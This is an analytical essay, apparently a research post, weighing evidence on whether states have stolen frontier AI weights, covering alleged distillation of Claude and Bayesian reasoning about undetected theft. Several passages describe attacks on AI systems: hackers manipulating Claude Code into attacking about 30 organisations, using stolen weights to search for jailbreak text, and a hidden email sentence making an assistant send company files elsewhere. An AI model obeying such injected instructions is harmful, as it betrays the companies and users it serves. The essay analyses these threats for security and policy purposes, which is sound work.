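Distillation probably saved Chinese firms considerable time and computing power, especially on reasoning and coding, but the public evidence doesn't show that it was the main reason they kept up. A firm still has to train a large model on trillions of tokens before a few billion tokens of Claude's answers can help much.

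### Whether the Chinese government was behind it

The agencies wrote that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". SecureWorld notes that this is an inference and that the advisory offers no direct evidence of state direction. The Next Web likewise warns against treating awareness as direction.

By the summer of 2026, the Chinese government certainly knew about the alleged distillation. Anthropic had publicly named three companies in February, and in July US officials raised the issue with Chinese regulators in Chengdu. According to AsiaOne, the Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting if it amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments. The advisory's word "likely" therefore matters only for the earlier period, starting in late 2024, when the government might or might not have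 known.

Reuters found official Chinese documents that encourage distillation to make AI cheaper and easier to use in manufacturing, but the documents contain no instruction to distill American models. A factory could follow the policy by distilling a large Chinese model into a small one. According to AskFuzz, researchers at a Chinese military university also described in 2024 how to make models smaller by distillation, but this shows interest in a common technique, not involvement in the campaigns against Claude.

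CyberScoop reports that the agencies see the scale of the campaigns as a sign that distillation is a critical part of China's AI industrial policy. Scale is weak evidence of government involvement, because the companies had an obvious commercial motive and Alibaba can afford millions of queries without state help. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction of distillation was reusing one expensive answer many times.

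Some of Anthropic's findings count against close government control. Moonshot allegedly sent Claude a surveillance request from a user whom Anthropic considers likely to be affiliated with the Chinese military. The request included footage from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, some outside military facilities. DeepSeek allegedly passed Claude requests from engineers building a case management system for a Chinese police bureau. A government directing these operations is unlikely to have wanted its security data on an American company's servers. It could have ordered the distillation and overlooked the rerouting of requests to Claude, but the simpler explanation is that the companies were acting for themselves and told neither their customers nor the authorities.

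Anthropic also found that some of the accounts Alibaba used carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Anthropic's explanation is that different organisations often buy access from the same resellers, so the shared accounts are not necessarily a sign of coordination.

If Chinese officials gave a company money or chips to distill Claude, that would count as state direction, but there is no public evidence that they did. Merely knowing about the campaigns and not stopping them would not count. The case resembles Ding's, in which Chinese policy rewarded people for bringing technology home but nobody showed that an official had asked him to take Google's files.

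### Whether distillation fulfills the predictions

Those who think the warnings have come true can point to the effects of distillation. Aschenbrenner feared that China would cancel out the effect of export controls by taking what American companies had learned. Distillation allegedly does this, and it gives Chinese developers abilities without the original safeguards, as a theft of weights would. RAND included imitating a model through its outputs among its 38 attack methods. On this view, the harm matters more than whether anyone stole a file.

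American officials increasingly describe distillation as theft. MeriTalk reports that Kratsios wrote of campaigns "to steal American AI", and the House bill has "Model Theft" in its title. The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* goes further and describes foreign entities "cracking into the United States's networks". Kratsios's memo, however, describes people querying models through accounts, which does not require breaking into a developer's network.

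The opposing view is that counting distillation changes the prediction after the fact. The forecasters who wrote about weights knew what distillation was and could have predicted it if they had meant it. They warned about hackers, spies and bribed employees, and recommended isolated networks and background checks. Those measures would not have stopped a customer from saving Claude's answers. If a prediction of weight theft also came true whenever a Chinese company caught up by improper means, the prediction would be very hard to prove false.

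Distillation and weight theft also require different defenses. A developer facing distillation has to decide how much to reveal to paying customers, and it can make its answers less useful to distillers or stop offering a model. The advisory suggests giving suspected distillers subtly altered answers without telling them, although The Next Web points out that ordinary customers might get worse answers by mistake. A developer cannot do anything about a stolen file, so it has to prevent weight theft by keeping intruders away from its servers.

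The second view is right about scoring the predictions, because forecasts should be judged by their wording. The first is right that part of the harm has probably occurred, and anyone who predicted in general terms that Chinese firms would take abilities from American models without permission deserves credit.

| Prediction | Does distillation fulfill it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| RAND: a determined state could get past the defences around weights | No | Collecting answers does not test those defences |
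| Aschenbrenner: key breakthroughs leak to China by June 2026 | Unclear | Answers and reasoning give hints about a secret training method but do not reveal the method itself |
| Harris and Harris: states were regularly stealing weights by early 2024 | No | The alleged campaigns began later and took no weights |
| Dean's poll: a state most likely steals frontier weights before 2030 | No | It requires both a state and stolen weights |
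| AI 2027: China steals the leading American model in February 2027 | No | OpenBrain has not released the model, so outsiders could not query it |

Distillation shows that capability can spread without weight theft, so it also doesn't establish the last of the four claims that a prediction of theft may make, that capability spreads *as a result of* the theft. Because capability can spread this way, a stolen model might add less to what China already has. Distillation also makes thefts harder to recognise from the outside, because a Chinese model that reasons and writes very much like Claude may have been trained on Claude's answers.

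## What the absence of an observed theft shows

Nobody has publicly confirmed that a state has stolen a frontier model's weights, though hackers, employees and rival companies have obtained much else from AI developers. The table compares the main cases with the four claims a warning may make: that someone could steal the weights, that a state tried, that it succeeded, and that capability spread as a result.

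| Case | What got out | State role | How it came to light | Which claims it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linwei Ding at Google, 2022–23 | Documents on AI chips and data centers | None proved | An outsider tipped off Google 19 months after the first upload | The first, weakly: he took documents, not weights |
| Hacker in OpenAI's staff forum, 2023 | Details of how OpenAI designed its systems | None known | Insiders told a newspaper | The first, weakly |
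| Russian hackers at Microsoft, 2023–24 | Executives' email and some access to source code | Russia's foreign intelligence service ran it | Microsoft detected and announced it within two months | The first, weakly |
| LLaMA and Mistral leaks, 2023–24 | Weights | None known | Someone put the files online | The first, for copies shared with outsiders |
| Recorder at OpenAI, 2026 | Possibly recordings of leadership meetings | Alleged contact with a Saudi royal | Staff found the device | None for weights |
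| Authorised tests at Anthropic and OpenAI, 2026 | Internal messages and private code | None | The testers were working under security programmes | The first, in part |
| Distillation of American models, 2024–26 | The models' answers | Alleged awareness, no proof of direction | Developers studied their own records | Capability spread, but without a theft of weights |

None of these cases shows a state trying to take weights. Russia's intrusion at Microsoft is the only one that a government certainly ran, and the hackers seem to have been after something else. Ding's files would have interested a commercial rival at least as much as a spy agency. Google meant some of the chips they described to give it an edge over Amazon and Microsoft and reduce its reliance on Nvidia, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

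The tests come closest to showing that an intruder could reach the weights. International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026) reports that researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI reached OpenAI's private code. The code is separate from the weights, but an intruder might learn from it where the weights are and which programs can load them.

The table contains only losses that somebody noticed. In three of the seven rows, the loss became known because a person talked or posted the files. If a state stole weights and kept them to itself, the theft would be much harder for outsiders to notice.

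### Four explanations for the quiet

One possible explanation is that no state has made a serious attempt, meaning an operation that aims at the weights and has enough people and time for a real chance. If so, we should expect state hackers to be pursuing other goals, and Chinese companies to be working hard to get American capabilities by other routes. Both are easy to find. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group, believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state, that had manipulated its programming tool Claude Code into attacking about 30 organisations. The targets included large technology firms, banks and government agencies, and a few of the attacks succeeded, according to the Financial Times' *Anthropic's Mythos AI model tests limits of global cyber defences*. These hackers wanted to use Claude, which they could do without its weights.

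Even so, at least one intelligence service has probably looked into stealing weights. Leading state groups can run many operations a year, and Anthropic has told investors about job applicants with false identities. The public record fits extensive reconnaissance without a full operation better than it fits a complete lack of interest.

States may have tried to steal weights and failed. If so, some of the failed attempts should have become public, because developers like to announce attacks they have stopped. No developer has announced a failed attempt to steal its weights. Anthropic publicised both the Claude Code campaign and the distillation of its models, and announcing a failed theft of its weights would make its security team look good and support its case for limits on chip exports.

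A long run of failed attempts is also unlikely because the defences are limited. Anthropic concedes that its own do not cover the most sophisticated state attackers. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Brundage expects that the security companies can afford will not stop sophisticated states from stealing future, very powerful systems. He adds that companies cannot simply require security clearances, because too many of their essential staff are not American citizens. If each serious attempt had a 30 percent chance of success, three attempts would all fail about a third of the time, but ten would all fail only about 3 percent of the time.

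Many attempts to steal weights could have failed early without anyone recognising their purpose. If a recruiter rejects a fake applicant or a filter blocks a malicious email, the company may never learn that the weights were the target.

**A theft may have happened without anyone noticing.** The victim would then have nothing to report, so any evidence would have to come from the thief's side. This sometimes happens, as in February 2024, when someone published internal files from I-Soon, a Chinese hacking contractor, including lists of its targets. No comparable leak has mentioned model weights, but a state would probably not trust a contractor that sells hacked phone records to police with an operation of this kind.

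The behaviour of Chinese companies is more informative. Alibaba allegedly collected 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026. With Claude's weights, it could have produced the same answers on its own machines, seen the reasoning that Anthropic hides, and recorded the probability of every possible token. The campaigns therefore suggest that the companies involved did not have the weights of the Claude models they were querying, although a company short of chips might still have found it convenient to use Anthropic's servers. The campaigns reveal much less about China's intelligence services, which might hold a stolen model and share it with no company.

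**If someone had noticed a theft and kept it secret**, we would expect abrupt changes at the victim, such as officials moving in, staff losing access, and whole systems going offline. Developers have hired counterintelligence staff and closed off parts of their offices, but they had good reasons to do so without a theft. The security reviews of December 2026 still placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below RAND's level 3. Mehta reports that Brianna Rosen, the former White House official, was also still asking the government to share classified threat assessments with them. If the government had known of a theft at either company, it would probably have started sharing those assessments already.

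For a discovered theft to stay out of the public record, everyone who knew about it would also have to keep quiet. Suppose 40 people know and each has a 2 percent chance per year of telling a reporter. The chance that all of them stay quiet for two years is 0.98⁸⁰, or about 20 percent. With eight people, it is 72 percent. A developer whose engineers had discovered the theft could hardly keep the number that low, but an intelligence agency that had learned of it from a source in Beijing might.

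Different explanations can be true of different countries and companies. For the best American models, the most likely explanation is that states have done some reconnaissance, failed at some early steps and not yet committed to a full operation. The next most likely is that a theft has occurred and gone undetected. It is less likely still that a company has detected a theft and kept it secret, because that would require good detection and unusual discretion, and the companies have shown little of either.

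### Why a capable state might hold back

An intelligence service deciding whether to steal weights has to consider cheaper alternatives. In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI wrote that distillation gives Chinese firms "significantly shorter AI development timelines" and lower training costs. Hiring an engineer from an American company is also cheaper than breaking into it, and usually legal.

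Open-weight models may be the best substitute for stolen weights when the purpose is hacking. Claude Mythos Preview's skill at finding software flaws made it an obvious target for spies in April 2026. *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that by the end of September, Anthropic was warning that Zhipu's GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, had comparable hacking abilities and weak safeguards. A spy who had stolen Mythos Preview in April would therefore have had about six months before anyone could download a model with similar hacking abilities.

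RAND allows up to a year for a standard operation by a leading state group. A team that began work on the day of a model's release and finished a year later would steal a model that Chinese companies had matched six months earlier. It would do better to establish lasting access to the developer's network and take the newest weights when it got the chance. Such an intruder might stay in the network for a long time without touching the weights, and to outsiders this would look the same as if there were no intruder.

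A lack of chips limits some uses of stolen weights but hardly affects others. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee argues that a country like Russia could not make money by selling access to a stolen model, because OpenAI has more chips and lower costs. Even if the stolen model were unreleased and better than anything on sale, the victim could respond by releasing it.

An intelligence service needs far less computing power than a country's businesses do. Suppose one eight-chip server, enough for a model the size of Kimi K3, can run 50 hacking agents at once. With 200 servers, or 1,600 chips, the service could run 10,000 agents, which is more than enough for espionage but far too few to serve those businesses.

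A state caught stealing weights could lose access to the developer, and perhaps to chips and trade. For this reason, Banerjee thinks a government would be unlikely to publish stolen weights. But the risk of exposure has not stopped China before. Its hackers took data on the C-17 military transport and 22 million security-clearance files, and China accepted the diplomatic consequences when these operations became public. The penalties for stealing weights would probably have to be much harsher to deter a theft.

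Finally, a state may be waiting for a better model, as China does in AI 2027. This makes sense only if it expects few chances. Suppose an attempt has a 40 percent chance of success today but only 25 percent next year, because the developer is improving its defences. If the state gets one attempt, it should wait only if next year's model is worth more than 1.6 times as much as today's (0.40 divided by 0.25). If it can try every year, it has no reason to wait. Banerjee raises the possibility of a single chance, then says that many chances would not be surprising, because security is hard. That seems right for companies at level 3, so waiting explains the absence of an observed theft less well than the cheap substitutes do.

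### Reasons to steal anyway

Anthropic could detect the Claude Code campaign because the hackers were using its own service. It could not watch someone running stolen weights in the same way. *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio and colleagues, adds that thieves face none of the reputational, legal or commercial pressures that push developers to deploy their models safely. But a state can get the same privacy from an open-weight model, so privacy is a reason to steal weights only when the stolen model has abilities that open models lack.

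A better reason to steal a model that is already on sale is to find its weaknesses. With the weights, an attacker can calculate how each small change to an input shifts the model's output, and so search quickly for text that makes it misbehave. An outsider has to search by trial and error through an account that the developer may close. An attack might be a sentence hidden in an email that makes an American company's AI assistant send the company's files elsewhere. Attacks developed on one model sometimes work on another, so open-weight models are a partial substitute here too. But attacks developed on the target's own weights are much more reliable, and those weights stay useful for as long as Americans use the model, even if China has better models.

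A government may also want a copy of a rival's model to learn how it could be used against them. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Chen Yixin, who heads China's Ministry of State Security, named Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking. Chen did not claim that anyone had used either model against China. But a ministry with those worries could use a copy of Mythos to search China's own power grids and banks for flaws before an American agency did. The article is evidence of a motive at the service most likely to carry out such a theft, but not of an attempt.

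Models that make discoveries in cryptography give states another motive for theft. Faisal reports that, according to the NSA, adversaries already collect encrypted information in the hope of reading it later. A state with a large store of intercepted messages would benefit from a model that could help decrypt them, even if it obtained the model years after intercepting them.

The most valuable model to steal would be an unreleased one that speeds up AI research. Banerjee imagines a model, used only inside OpenAI, that makes research five times faster. A lagging country that stole it could in principle do five months of research in one, though it would gain less if it had few chips for experiments. A thief could learn the model's architecture from the weights but, in Banerjee's view, not much else about how the company built it, unless the model had been trained on internal documents. In that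 case the thief might be able to ask it about the company's methods, though a reader who commented on Banerjee's post doubted that this would work on current models. Banerjee adds that anyone able to take the weights has probably already taken many of the company's secrets.

Banerjee thinks another state might pay more than $100 million for stolen weights, but only if nothing nearly as good were available for free. That condition makes selling the weights less attractive than the price alone suggests.

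The substitutes remove most of the motive for stealing a released model just to have a good one. The plausible targets that remain are unreleased models and widely used ones whose flaws a state wants to exploit. A thief would have good reason to hide either kind of theft, so the absence of an observed theft is weaker evidence that none has happened.

### How far silence should lower the probability

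Let p be the probability, before considering the silence, that a state has stolen frontier weights. Let d be the chance that such a theft, if it happened, would be public by now. If there was a theft, the probability of silence is 1 − d. If there was none, silence is certain, assuming that nobody credible reports a theft that did not happen. By Bayes' rule, the updated probability of a theft is

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

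If the probability of a theft (p) is 0.5 and the probability that a theft becomes public (d) is 0.2, then 50 of 100 equally likely histories contain a theft, which becomes public in 10 and stays hidden in 40. The other 50 contain no theft. Someone who has seen no public report of a theft is in one of the 90 remaining histories, 40 of which contain a theft, so the updated probability of a theft is 40/90, or about 0.44.

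| Initial probability of a theft (p) | After silence, d = 0.2 | After silence, d = 0.5 | After silence, d = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 0.9 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.64 |

The calculation is simpler in odds, the probability of a theft divided by the probability of no theft. The absence of an observed theft multiplies the odds by 1 − d, whatever they were before, where d is the probability that a theft would have become public. Someone who starts at a probability of 0.5 would drop to about 0.44 if they think d is 0.2, and to about 0.17 if they think it is 0.8. The value of d depends on how well developers detect thefts and how freely people talk about them, so arguing about the motives of Chinese spies will not settle a disagreement over it.

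d is the chance that someone outside the thief's organisation has noticed the theft, multiplied by the chance that the news has since become public. Dean's forecasters gave the US government roughly an even chance of finding out within a month. If the chance of anyone noticing within a year or two is 60 percent, and half of the thefts noticed become public in that time, then d is 0.3, and an initial probability of 0.5 falls to 0.41. Both inputs are guesses, but a d of 0.8 is hard to defend for a theft by an intelligence service. Even if developers noticed 90 percent of such thefts, nearly nine in ten of those would have to be public already for d to reach 0.8.

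The value of d depends heavily on the type of thief. An activist who stole weights would probably post them online, as happened with LLaMA, so d would be close to 1, and the lack of any public sign nearly rules out such a theft. For a ministry that used the model to look for flaws in American software, d would be close to 0.

For recent thefts, d is even lower, because exposure takes time, often years in past espionage cases. Suppose 70 percent of thefts eventually become public, half of these within two years, half of the remainder in the next two, and so on.

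| Time since the theft | Chance that it is public (d) | Updated probability, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 11% | 47% |
| 1 year | 21% | 44% |
| 2 years | 35% | 39% |
| 4 years | 53% | 32% |

The most attractive models to steal are also the newest. Mythos Preview appeared in 2026, so any theft of it would be at most several months old, and the lack of a known theft is very weak evidence that no one has stolen it. The evidence is stronger for GPT-4, released in 2023, but a theft of that model would now matter to few people.

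The same correction applies to forecasts that assume a constant risk. A forecaster who in April 2025 gave a 90 percent chance of a theft by the end of 2029 implied a 55 percent chance of one by the end of November 2026. If d is 0.2, the absence of an observed theft lowers the 55 percent only to 49 percent.

### Two ways to misread the silence

The first mistake is to treat the lack of a publicly known theft as proof that none occurred, which amounts to setting d at 1. Anyone who reasoned this way about OpenAI in early 2024 would have wrongly concluded that nobody had broken into its internal systems. A hacker had done so a year earlier, and the company's staff knew, but the break-in was not yet public.

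This mistake also confuses two of the four claims. Even if we knew that no state had stolen any weights, they might still be easy to steal, because states may not have tried. If China has held off mainly because it has cheap substitutes, it could start stealing weights as soon as an American developer builds a model that it can neither distill nor match.

The absence of a publicly known theft also cannot raise the probability that one occurred, even if skilled spies leave no trace. In the formula, the updated probability equals p when a theft could never become public (d = 0), and is below p at any higher value of d. Most of the well-resourced state attacks known to RAND's experts stayed secret, which is a good reason to choose a low d but not a reason to choose a higher p.

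A lack of reports would be suspicious, however, if a developer had published its security incidents every quarter and then suddenly stopped without explanation. Nobody has pointed to such a change in behaviour at OpenAI or Anthropic.

People sometimes make the second mistake by confusing a planning assumption with a belief. Harris and Harris, for example, advise assuming that China has every algorithmic secret. A security team can sensibly plan as if an intruder were already in its network, because the precautions are a small burden compared with the loss they could prevent. But that doesn't mean the team should bet that an intruder is there, or that a journalist should report it as a fact.

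### What would change a fair-minded person's mind

A closed Chinese model that matched an American one in ways that outputs alone could not explain would be strong evidence of theft. Equal benchmark scores would not be enough. There is reason to doubt, for example, that Zhipu used stolen weights to build GLM-5.3, even though the model reportedly reached Mythos's level in hacking and Anthropic had seen no attempts to distill Mythos as of September. Zhipu published GLM-5.3's weights, which lets Anthropic compare them with its own, and a company that had stolen Mythos would be foolish to allow that. Hacking ability also tends to grow with programming ability, which Zhipu could have developed itself or distilled from other models.

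Matching peculiarities would be much stronger evidence of theft than matching abilities. Banerjee suggests that a developer train its model to respond in a special way to a secret passphrase, which the developer could then enter into any suspect model available online. A passphrase of twelve random words would not come up in a distiller's queries, so a correct response would almost certainly mean that the model descended from the original weights. Closely matching next-token probabilities after strings of nonsense would also be hard to explain by distillation. Further training might erase such signs, so a negative result would not rule out theft. The developer can also test only the models it can access.

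Documents could settle the matter without access to the model. An indictment describing a server in China that held the weights would be enough, or a leaked progress report like those Su Bin's hackers sent their superiors about the C-17. An unnamed official's statement that theft is common should count for much less, since several such statements have already appeared and none has led to a confirmed case.

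An explicit statement from US intelligence agencies that they knew of no theft would be stronger evidence against theft than the absence of news, though the agencies can miss things and may have reasons to mislead. Continued distillation would also be mild evidence against theft, because Chinese firms that keep paying for answers from each new American model probably do not have its weights.

The most useful evidence would come from staged thefts. Suppose a developer let a skilled outside team try to remove a dummy weight file 20 times over a year, without warning its security staff, and published the results. If the staff caught 18 of the attempts, we would have much better grounds for thinking that someone would notice a real theft. Provided the developer had also promised to disclose any theft, the lack of a report would then be stronger evidence that none had happened. If the staff caught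 only three, the lack of a report would be almost no evidence of that.
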